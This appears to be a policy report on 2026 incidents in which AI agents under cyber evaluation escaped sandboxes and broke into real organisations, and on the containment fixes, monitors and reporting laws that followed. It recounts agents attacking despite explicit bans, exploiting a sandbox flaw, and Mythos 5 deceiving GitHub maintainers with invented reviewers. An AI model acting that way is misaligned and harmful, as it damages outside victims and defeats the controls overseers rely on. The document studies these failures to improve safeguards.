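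In the November case, Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, but they still can't check the undisclosed evidence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues against relying on METR. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared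 embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor.

The objection about authority is the strongest of these, since METR could address the others by hiring more people or moving to another building. It has the money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its ties also don't appear to have silenced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Some of the criticism has been political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and some of whose members worry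 a great deal about AI.

METR has a different conflict of interest in reviewing AISI, which is one of its donors and partners, because it has a reason not to offend a funder. METR's testing platform is also built on AISI's software, so METR knows the tools unusually well but may share AISI's assumptions about how to use them. METR also competes to some extent with Irregular for access to developers' models and staff time.

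METR (2026) also reported on its own evaluations, disclosing on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties and promising a more detailed update. Because METR is reporting on itself, a reviewer from outside the small group of AI evaluators would be better placed to check the statement. Anthropic has begun working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which widens the choice of reviewers, although a large consultancy may have commercial ties of its own.

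### Who should investigate the next failure

METR set out its own proposal on 28 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. The investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

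To do this, they would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR would also like tests that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first. Its work at OpenAI was a narrower inquiry, in which the investigators had transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model and no mandate to look for causes in training.

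Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal investigator instead. In a Guardian article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and can demand documents and testimony. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records after a crash.

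They would limit these powers to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority to avoid duplicate inquiries. The investigator could also bring in outside experts such as METR, so the two proposals are compatible. They differ mainly in what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate.

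Voluntary investigation has the advantage of speed. METR published its findings 28 days after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Congress would have to create a federal investigator, which would then have to hire people with scarce and expensive skills. Developers may also speak more freely to researchers they have invited than to officials who could help build a case against them. A federal body could also come under political pressure, which critics already fear at the US government's testing centre.

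The argument for legal powers is that some developers would rather not cooperate. House members complained to OpenAI in a letter on 10 August, which Rep. Casar's office published, that it had not yet released the relevant logs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to the subcommittee's chairman, whom Liu (2026) quotes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI was still more open than Google, which confirmed its incidents only after a press report. A voluntary system works best for developers that already want to disclose, whose reports least need checking.

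A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Audits might catch an open connection before it caused harm, but an auditor who checks a developer's security may not be equipped to reconstruct what an agent did over 34 hours on someone else's network.

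None of these arrangements fits the evaluators' incidents very well. A US investigator could demand Anthropic's or Google's records of Irregular's tests, which would provide much of the evidence needed for a reliable total. Getting Irregular's own records from Tel Aviv would be harder. The investigator would have no power over AISI, which is part of the British government. Britain would need its own investigator, outside the department that runs AISI, or an agreement that lets another country's investigator see the evidence.

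## How testing was changed after the incidents

AISI changed its tests without waiting for METR's findings. After stopping the related runs on 28 July 2026, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to tightening internet controls, monitoring tests live and improving test design before resuming them. On 1 October AISI reported that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations that week. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. During the pause, which lasted about nine weeks, AISI continued less risky work, such as testing GPT-6 Astra in simulated challenges.

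### Which failure each change addresses

AISI no longer gives agents internet access in its cyber tests, which it had previously allowed to make the tests more realistic. In August it was building more flexible, fine-grained controls to preserve some of that realism, and it said staff would have to justify internet access each time. Switching access off is cruder but quicker, which suggests the finer controls were not ready. An agent in an offline sandbox can still reach its model, because the scaffold passes messages between them.

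AISI also blocks outgoing traffic at two layers, so one forgotten setting no longer opens a route to the internet. For example, an evaluator could put one block in the virtual machine's network settings and another in a firewall around the whole research platform. If each block is missing in one run out of 100, and the two fail independently, both will be missing in one run out of 10,000. The benefit is much smaller if an engineer copies both settings from the same faulty template.

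A new monitor watches each test as it runs and can halt it. In July, AISI had only a general security alarm, which took about three days to detect anything. Live monitoring might have stopped Mythos 5 before it invented its false reviewers. Evaluators commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

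AISI's prompts now set explicit limits on what agents may do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a clear ban, so written limits can only supplement the network blocks. But if an agent breaks an explicit rule, the evaluator knows that vague instructions were not to blame.

AISI also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Some of the July prompts had barred the agent from a network it needed. An engineer can catch such a mistake by writing a script that follows the intended solution from the agent's starting point, using only what the prompt allows. The prompt is wrong if the script has to cross a forbidden network to reach the flag.

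Finally, automated checks take place before a run starts. A simple check would try to reach a public website from inside the sandbox and block the run if it connected. This would have caught Irregular's open connection on the first day. Automation matters because people skip manual checks when they are in a hurry, and Irregular's chief executive cited time pressure in explaining his company's error.

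AISI called this the first phase of the work, and some of its evaluations had not yet resumed. It warned that the controls reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. In August it had also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, but by late October its blog listed no separate report on that audit. The audit could matter as much as the new controls, because old transcripts may contain undiscovered incidents, as Anthropic's did.

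### Changes at Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI

Irregular's main reported change, cutting off internet access, is similar to AISI's. Two specialists quoted by Semafor drew different lessons from the failures. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, thought evaluators probably needed "new best practices". Mittelsteadt's point fits Irregular, which had left open a connection that was supposed to be closed, while Fredrikson's fits AISI better because its settings had been common practice among evaluators.

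Anthropic has resumed external cyber tests with a new classifier that checks what a model is about to do. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the classifier can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a human reviewer. This could protect outsiders even if a contractor sets up the sandbox wrongly. But the classifier still has to let the model attack the practice network. It also lets the developer see the evaluator's unpublished tasks, which AISI's proposed no-logging guarantees were meant to prevent.

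Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its earlier internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's sandbox and reached anything outside without authorisation. It did find several configuration faults that models had exploited, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic then moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger isolation and had unreleased models attack the virtual machine software to find weaknesses. Near misses like these faults are useful to know about because an evaluator that reports only actual harm will have few cases to learn from.

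On 4 August OpenAI promised to review the terms on which it lets others test its models. The review would cover how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting.

Several of these terms would have helped in July. Rules on credentials could have barred GPT-5.6 Sol from using the GitHub credential it found. Stop conditions specify in advance what ends a run, such as any contact with an address outside the practice network, so nobody has to decide during the run whether an agent has gone too far. A notification rule could have required AISI to send OpenAI a first warning within a day; it took six days. OpenAI planned to begin the review within weeks but did not commit to publishing the outcome.

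In October OpenAI also stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The change affects OpenAI's own systems, not tests by outsiders. But it addresses a concern of Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators want to start testing during training for this reason. They would then need even better containment, because an unfinished model may have had less safety training.

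### Which changes an outsider can verify

The public cannot check most of these changes, though an auditor or client with access to the systems could check more.

| Organisation | Change | What the public can verify | What someone with access could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No internet access, two layers of blocking | Nothing directly | Try to connect to an outside address, with each block switched off in turn |
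| AISI | Live monitor | Nothing directly | Stage a harmless violation and time the response |
| AISI | Limits in prompts, solvability checks | The wording, if AISI publishes its prompts | Read the prompts and follow the intended solution |
| Irregular | No internet access until it has a new process | Nothing directly | Try to connect from a client's test |
| Irregular | White paper on secure testing | All of it, once Irregular publishes it | Compare it with Irregular's own tests |
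| Anthropic | Classifier that can block actions | Nothing directly | Stage a harmless violation |
| Anthropic | Search of old internal transcripts | Only the reported results | Repeat the search on a sample |
| OpenAI | Review of terms for outside tests | The new terms, if OpenAI publishes them | Compare contracts from before and after |
| OpenAI | No internet access during training | Nothing directly | Inspect the training systems |

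The connection tests take minutes, and their results are hard to dispute. A client could ask for one before every test. Transcript searches are harder to verify, because the auditor needs to know that the sample came from a complete set.

### Advice to other organisations

In October AISI addressed testing across the whole industry rather than its own tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. AISI identifies the new practices and controls it considers most urgent, and wants developers and others to help turn them into best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

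AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", and it couldn't easily do so because it tests models only with their developers' consent. Developers can still give a voluntary standard some force by writing it into their contracts with evaluators, much as browser makers required certificate authorities to follow the industry's rules to be included in their root stores. But developers can also leave out a standard they dislike.

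The Australian government published more specific advice on testing on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is for organisations that test a model's hacking ability, especially with reduced safeguards. It recommends the following steps:

- Work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Give the agent few permissions and credentials that expire quickly and are easy to revoke.
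- Test the emergency shutdown procedure before it is needed.
- Use the lessons from incidents to improve later tests.

It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and Mythos 5's conduct at AISI supports this. The advice to rehearse a shutdown is less obvious but just as important. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its alarm, but an evaluator who has never tried to stop 50 agents at once may discover during an emergency that some of them restart automatically.

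### The setup error in Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, gives an early indication of how well the new system works. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted way in, so the agents had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

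AISI also disclosed that a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this "head start", the disabled safeguards and the lack of a security team watching the network among the reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company.

For example, suppose an agent is meant to start with a temporary worker's account that can open only one shared folder, but by mistake the account can also open the IT department's folder, which contains a list of passwords. An agent that uses the list skips the first part of the attack, so its score is little evidence of whether it could have completed that part without the list.

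Repeating the test does not remove the bias if every run starts with the same extra access. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still good evidence against luck, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage this only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The surest way to measure the effect of the extra access is to repeat some runs with the intended access. The computing would cost little, as Thesis9 puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50.

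The comparison between models may be valid despite the error. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed, the newer models are clearly better at this kind of attack. It is less certain how well they would do against a network with the intended restrictions.

AISI's new checks might not catch this kind of error. A solvability check finds tasks that are too hard, but extra access makes a task easier, so the task would pass. Zero Energy also has no planted route for an engineer to follow, which makes it difficult to confirm that the task is solvable. It would help if, before the first run, a program listed everything the starting account can open and compared the list with the design.

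### Why errors that affect only results need reporting

The Zero Energy error gave the agents an advantage inside a simulation, so no one outside the test had to change a password. It could still mislead people who rely on the result. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is probably good advice either way, but an organisation deciding how much to spend on its defences should know about the error.

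An error that makes a model look weaker than it is can do more damage than one that makes it look stronger, because the developer may release the model with inadequate safeguards. Errors that understate a model's abilities are also easier to miss, because people are more likely to question a surprising success than an ordinary failure.

The same fault can harm outsiders and spoil the results. AISI's faulty prompts in July pushed some agents towards GitHub and made the task an unfair measure of hacking ability. Irregular's open connection may have raised some scores and lowered others. An agent that looked up a published solution would score too well, while one that spent 30 hours attacking a real company might never return to the practice target. A developer that relied on those scores needs to know which ones to discard.

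AISI deserves credit for reporting an error that weakened its most striking result. It also reported only "completed" runs as successes. The twelfth GPT-6 Astra run is public knowledge, so a sceptical reader can count it as a failure and get 11 successes out of 12.

### What secure testing costs

Offline tests are less realistic, which matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. If AISI ran Zero Energy under its October rules, the two Astra models succeeded without downloading anything, and internet access could hardly have improved their perfect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, since it might have succeeded with a tool from the internet.

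To compare new scores with old ones, AISI could rerun older models without internet access. If a model that once completed an average of 20 steps of an attack now completes 17, the loss of internet access probably explains most of the drop. Newer models may rely on the internet more or less than older ones, so adjusting their scores by the same amount would be only a rough correction.

Security also takes time. During AISI's nine-week pause, developers kept improving their models. At the rate METR estimated for software engineering, AI ability grows by about 40% in nine weeks. False alarms cause shorter delays. If an evaluator has 48 hours for a test that takes 34, and the monitor wrongly halts the run after 20 hours, there isn't enough time to start again. Staff may then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Developers could remove much of this pressure by giving evaluators more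 time.

These costs are hardest on small evaluators. A university group of three has far less money and government support than AISI, but it needs the same protections because its agents can do just as much damage. Just having someone available at all hours to respond to an alarm takes four or five full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 37.5), before allowing for holidays and sickness. A monitor that automatically halts runs reduces this burden. A small group can also limit its tests to times when someone is at work, though a 34-hour run won't fit into a working day.

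Free software reduces some of the cost. AISI's engineering playbook links to open-source code and is meant for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation building a platform from scratch. Users can adopt one component without the rest. AISI released the playbook in June, when it still allowed open internet access in its own cyber ranges, so users should check the network settings against its October changes. AISI has since released optstop, which ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. This reduces the number of runs, which saves money and gives agents fewer chances to do harm.

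Small evaluators could also share a secure testing facility run by a government institute or a company. This would spread the cost of monitoring and network security over many users, but any mistake at the facility would affect many users too, as happened with Irregular's clients. Someone other than the operator would need to inspect the facility regularly, and small evaluators would still need enough expertise to question its results.

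## What evaluators must report, and how their reports compare

If a model breaks into a stranger's server during a test, its developer may have to report the break-in to an authority in California or the EU, but the evaluator that ran the test usually doesn't have to. AI incident laws place that duty on the company that trained the model, so evaluators mainly fall under older laws on data protection and hacking.

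### The duties in December 2026

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
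| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| EU and UK data protection law | Organisations that control personal data | Breaches likely to put people at risk | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator |
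| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | Essential services, data centres and certain technology providers | Significant cyber incidents | The regulator and the NCSC | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a fuller report |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. No known incident in an evaluator's tests in 2026 came close to that scale. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Mythos 5 lied to strangers on GitHub, not to Anthropic, so its conduct at AISI probably falls outside the definition.

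Members of the public can also report incidents to the Californian office, so an evaluator can report one voluntarily. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

The EU rules are more likely to cover a break-in during a test. The code gives developers who have signed it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so if they were serious enough, its deadline was 29 July. Its report of 30 July doesn't mention telling the AI Office. Meta has not signed the code but still has to report serious incidents under the Act. The code also asks developers to make it easier for third parties to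 report incidents, but this doesn't oblige evaluators to report them.

The EU code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so any delay by the evaluator in telling the developer adds to the time before a report is due. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, which is longer than the EU code allows for the developer's report. A deadline in the evaluator's contract would close most of this gap without a new law.

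### Data protection and hacking law

Data protection law can put the first duty to report a breach on the victim. If an agent copies a dental clinic's patient list, the clinic controls that data and must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the clinic never notices the break-in, it won't report it. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says that extracting production data created legal risks for both Anthropic and the company its model had attacked, and that regulators would typically expect to be told of such a breach. The evaluator may also have duties, since the patient list is now on its machines, but it is unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or both would be responsible for the copy.

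Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punish unauthorised access but don't require anyone to report it. Liability under both depends on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to apply when an AI agent chose the target. An engineer who left a connection open by mistake is unlikely to have intended a break-in, but an evaluator that gave an unmonitored agent open internet access now, after the incidents of 2026, would find it harder to call the result an accident.

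These hacking laws don't require an evaluator to report its own failures, and a detailed report could become evidence against the evaluator. The Record asked Anthropic and Irregular whether law enforcement had contacted them, and neither answered.

### Britain's plans

Britain is considering a duty that would cover AI incidents directly. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how to understand AI incidents so that others could learn from them (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also mentions serious incidents, and says the government will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

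The government intends to do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tabled an AI amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Bill is due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

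The Bill was designed for hospitals, water companies and their technology suppliers. It would require some technology providers to warn customers whom an incident had probably harmed, but the people an evaluator harms are usually not its customers. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no relationship with AISI, so a duty to warn customers would not have applied. The secondary legislation would have to name evaluators, and should require them to warn anyone their agents affect.

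Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident. She also wanted it paired with live oversight of agents, because incidents keep coming to light months late. Her company sells security products, so it stands to gain from such a rule, but Irregular's six months of undetected break-ins support her point.

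AISI did some of this without being told to. It briefed the NCSC and other authorities on the day it detected the incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That would have met the Bill's 24-hour deadline. But AISI is part of the government and works closely with the NCSC, and an evaluator in Tel Aviv or California without those ties might not know whom to contact.

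### Seven reports compared

The table below compares AISI, Irregular and Anthropic with three organisations that suffered break-ins and with Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority whose 2020 report is routine. The notification and publication lags are both measured from discovery. Irregular and DigiNotar gave few dates, so their lags come mostly from others' accounts.

| | AISI, 2026 | Irregular, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | FireEye, 2020 | MITRE, 2024 | DigiNotar, 2011 | Let's Encrypt, 2020 |
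|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detected it | Its security team | A client | Its own search, after OpenAI's disclosure | Its own staff | MITRE itself | A routine internal test | A user noticed a problem, staff found the bug |
| Detection lag | 3 days | About 6 months | 3 to 8 months | Unknown | 92 to 110 days | 32 days | 219 days |
| Notification lag | 7 days at most for GitHub, others undated | Not stated | 3 days for the July victims it could reach | Not stated | 18 days at most | No warning before exposure | Hours, by public notice |
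| Publication lag | 7 days | 18 days | 6 days | 1 to 3 weeks | 18 days at most | 40 days, and by others | Hours |
| Number of events | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | "A handful of cases" | 3 incidents, later 4 | 1 theft | 1 intrusion | 531 rogue certificates, list incomplete | 3,048,289 certificates |
| Cause | Open internet access, faulty prompts, no live monitoring | Accidental internet access, a name shared with a real site | Accidental internet access | Unknown at first | Flaws in a supplier's product, missed movement inside the network | Intruder controlled the certificate servers | Software bug |
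| Dated fixes | No deadlines, changes reported on 1 October | None | No deadlines, changes reported on 31 August | Detection rules the same day | Detection scripts on 22 May | None | Bug fixed the same day, revocation set for 4 March |
| Outside review | METR, no findings yet | None announced | METR, no findings yet | FBI and Microsoft helped investigate | Outside experts helped investigate | Fox-IT, published | Public questions on its ticket |

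In four of the six cases with a known detection lag, the organisation took far longer to discover the problem than to publish it. Legal deadlines begin at discovery, so they would barely have shortened the total delay before publication. Even if Irregular had published on the day Anthropic told it about the fault, the public would not have known until about six months after the first break-in.

AISI and Anthropic published about as quickly as FireEye and probably faster than MITRE. The Record reported in August that security professionals thought the summer's disclosures fell short of normal practice in the technology industry. The table supports that criticism of Irregular, which disclosed little beyond the cause, but it doesn't support criticism of how quickly AISI and Anthropic published.

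Readers can't use the counts to rank the organisations, because each organisation counted something different. Let's Encrypt has by far the largest number and the second-longest known detection lag, although its bug did little damage. AISI's count is more useful than most because it comes with the number of runs.

The AI organisations are weakest at setting deadlines for fixes. FireEye and MITRE gave other organisations something they could use, and Let's Encrypt announced a specific time for revocation, so outsiders could see whether it missed the deadline. AISI and Anthropic reported changes only after making them, which is better than never reporting back. But without a deadline, nobody can tell whether a fix is late, and an organisation can quietly drop one that proves difficult.

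Outside review is incomplete for both AISI and Anthropic, and METR's findings could change their columns in the table, including the counts. Let's Encrypt's review took the least effort. Anyone could ask it a question in public, and it was expected to answer.

### What other evaluators have said about their own runs

METR said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, which is more than most evaluators have reported. Apollo Research and the US centre do not appear to have published anything about searching their past runs. The US centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so its silence about its past runs isn't surprising.

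Silence is weak evidence of a clean record, because a silent evaluator may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept it private, or never searched. Google said nothing for seven weeks while it knew that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Irregular had nothing to report in June because it didn't know what its agents had done.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of evaluators have had a containment failure and half of those report it, while 20% of evaluators without a failure announce that they have searched and found nothing. Out of 100 evaluators, 15 would be silent with a failure and 56 silent without one. A silent evaluator would therefore have about a 21% chance (15 ÷ 71) of having had a failure, not much below the 30% for evaluators in general. Readers will learn little from silence as long as most evaluators with clean records don't announce them.

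Some evaluators may have few failures of their own to find. If Apollo Research tests an agent for hidden goals in an offline sandbox with invented company emails, the agent can't easily break into a real company. But outsiders don't know how many of Apollo's tests have had internet access. They also don't know this about the government institutes modelled on AISI, which exist in 10 other countries according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

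Whether an evaluator finds no incidents also depends on how well it searches. Anthropic could check its second search against the four incidents it already knew about. An evaluator with no known incidents could instead plant 20 invented transcripts of break-ins among its real transcripts and publish how many its search found. It should also say how many runs it searched, which ones it left out and whether it compared the transcripts with network logs. METR could include these details in the fuller update it has promised.

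### The case for compulsory publication

Some victims will learn of an intrusion only from a public report. Anthropic could write to the companies it had identified, but 15 systems had installed Mythos 5's harmful package, and an evaluator may not be able to trace every owner. A public report helps these victims only if it includes technical details, such as the package's name and the hour it was online, so that anyone can check their own records. Anthropic gave the technical details to PyPI but left them out of its July report.

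Even a victim that notices an attack may not know who was behind it. Hugging Face raised the alarm about an attack by an AI agent five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, according to The Record. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate as though the attacker were a criminal. Safety filters also stopped its security team from using leading commercial models to analyse the attack commands, so the team had to run an openly available model on its own machines.

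Publication can also make a private warning more believable. An email from a stranger that says "our AI broke into your server, please change your passwords" looks like a scam. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 British adults, from a company that sells email software, in which 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A clinic that receives such an email could check the evaluator's website for a matching announcement and a phone number.

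Another argument is that evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Irregular's open connection affected models from four developers. OpenAI says that Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other developers, so Irregular did share some of the warning privately. But an evaluator with no links to Irregular or its clients would have heard nothing and might have left a similar connection open.

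People who rely on test results, such as developers choosing safeguards, also need to know how reliable the tester is. If an evaluator has misconfigured three of its last 10 tests, those people should know that before they act on the results of the next one. Private notices could tell victims what they need to know, and a confidential bulletin could do the same for other evaluators, but a hospital or a journalist could judge the evaluator's record only if its failures were published.

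### The case against it

Victims may not want publicity. A report that describes a small company's weak passwords could embarrass it or attract other attackers, even without naming it. In July Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. This is a good reason to keep transcripts private, but a report can give the dates, number of victims, cause and fixes without identifying anyone.

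The risk of helping attackers is smaller in most of the 2026 cases. Irregular's agents mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, which criminals already know. The exception is a new flaw in widely used software, like the one OpenAI's models exploited to leave their sandbox. An evaluator should not describe such a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it, but can report immediately that an agent escaped.

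Client contracts can also forbid publication, as Irregular's may have done. A law requiring disclosure would solve this problem more easily than voluntary disclosure could, since contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires. It would also help evaluators that want to disclose, because a client couldn't punish them for complying or switch to a rival that promised not to publish.

Legal exposure is harder to dismiss. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). An evaluator's lawyer could reasonably conclude that a frank list of causes would help the next plaintiff. AISI's admission that it did not revisit its judgement on internet access quickly enough is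 useful to other evaluators, but a claimant would also want to quote it.

The suit is weaker evidence against disclosure than it looks, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and silence would probably not have protected OpenAI for long. A law could also limit how courts use evaluators' incident reports, provided that it didn't shield the underlying logs. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and rely on other evidence.

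The most serious problem with compulsory publication is that it would give evaluators a reason not to look for incidents. An evaluator with 100,000 old transcripts might expect to spend £30,000 searching them, find one incident, and then face £1 million in legal bills. If it has to publish only the incidents it finds, its cheapest option is to leave the transcripts unread or delete them early. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was voluntary, and a badly designed law could have discouraged it.

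Outsiders can check certificates but not an evaluator's transcripts. A duty to publish would therefore also have to require evaluators to keep records for a fixed period, search them by a stated method and let an inspector repeat the search on a sample. Penalties should also be much lower for incidents that evaluators find themselves than for those found by others.

### Confidential reports of near misses

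A near miss is a fault that could have led to harm but didn't. An engineer might find an open connection before any agent uses it, or an agent might try to log in to a real company's server and fail. Near misses are probably more common than break-ins and less embarrassing to report. A reporting scheme would collect cases like the configuration faults that Anthropic found in its internal tests.

The US aviation scheme that Kevin Mandia of FireEye recommended to Congress could be a model for this. Pilots and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. For AI tests, a neutral body could take NASA's role and send bulletins to every evaluator, for example to warn them that a certain cloud setting leaves a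 sandbox online after a restart.

Anonymity would be much weaker than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a few organisations that test frontier models. Many readers could identify an organisation from a description such as "a contractor that runs long cyber scenarios for four developers", so the body would sometimes have to leave out the circumstances and describe only the fault. It would also need rules for handling evidence. Irregular argues that organisations should share material such as transcripts only under a framework they have agreed in advance. This is sensible, because they would otherwise have to negotiate confidentiality terms during an emergency.

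Confidential reporting suits near misses because there are no victims to warn. It would be a poor substitute for publication after an agent has entered somebody's system. If Irregular had only reported confidentially in July, the public would not have learned from its report that a fourth developer was involved. Confidential reporting also depends on somebody noticing the fault.

### Publication after a delay

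A law could instead require evaluators to warn the developer, the authorities and any known victims within a few days, and to publish a report later. A 45-day limit for publishing, the CERT Coordination Center's normal period for software flaws, would leave time to reach most victims and fix the flaw. The evaluator could ask a regulator for an extension if the flaw was still dangerous.

A 45-day deadline would have made little difference to how the incidents of 2026 were reported. AISI and Irregular both published well within 45 days. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July, so a similar limit for developers would have expired in mid-September, only days before Google confirmed the press report. Rules on the contents of reports would have made a difference, because Irregular would have had to give dates and a total that included the Gemini incidents, even if it left out Google's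 name.

A short delay also allows better reports. An evaluator could publish the basic facts early, as certificate authorities do, and analyse the model's behaviour later, in the full report.

### Public tickets and withdrawal of access

Developers could copy the browser makers and require evaluators to open a public ticket for each incident, answer questions and report progress on promised fixes. An evaluator that hid incidents or kept missing its own deadlines would lose access to new models. This would need no legislation, and a few developers acting together could impose it quickly.

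But developers are not neutral in the way browser makers were. A ticket about Irregular's tests would also be a public record of what Claude or Gemini did to a real company. Google preferred not to publish its incidents at all, so it would have had little reason to punish Irregular for staying quiet. A developer could also use the rule as a pretext to shut out an evaluator whose results it disliked. AISI would have no defence against this because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it relies on developers' goodwill.

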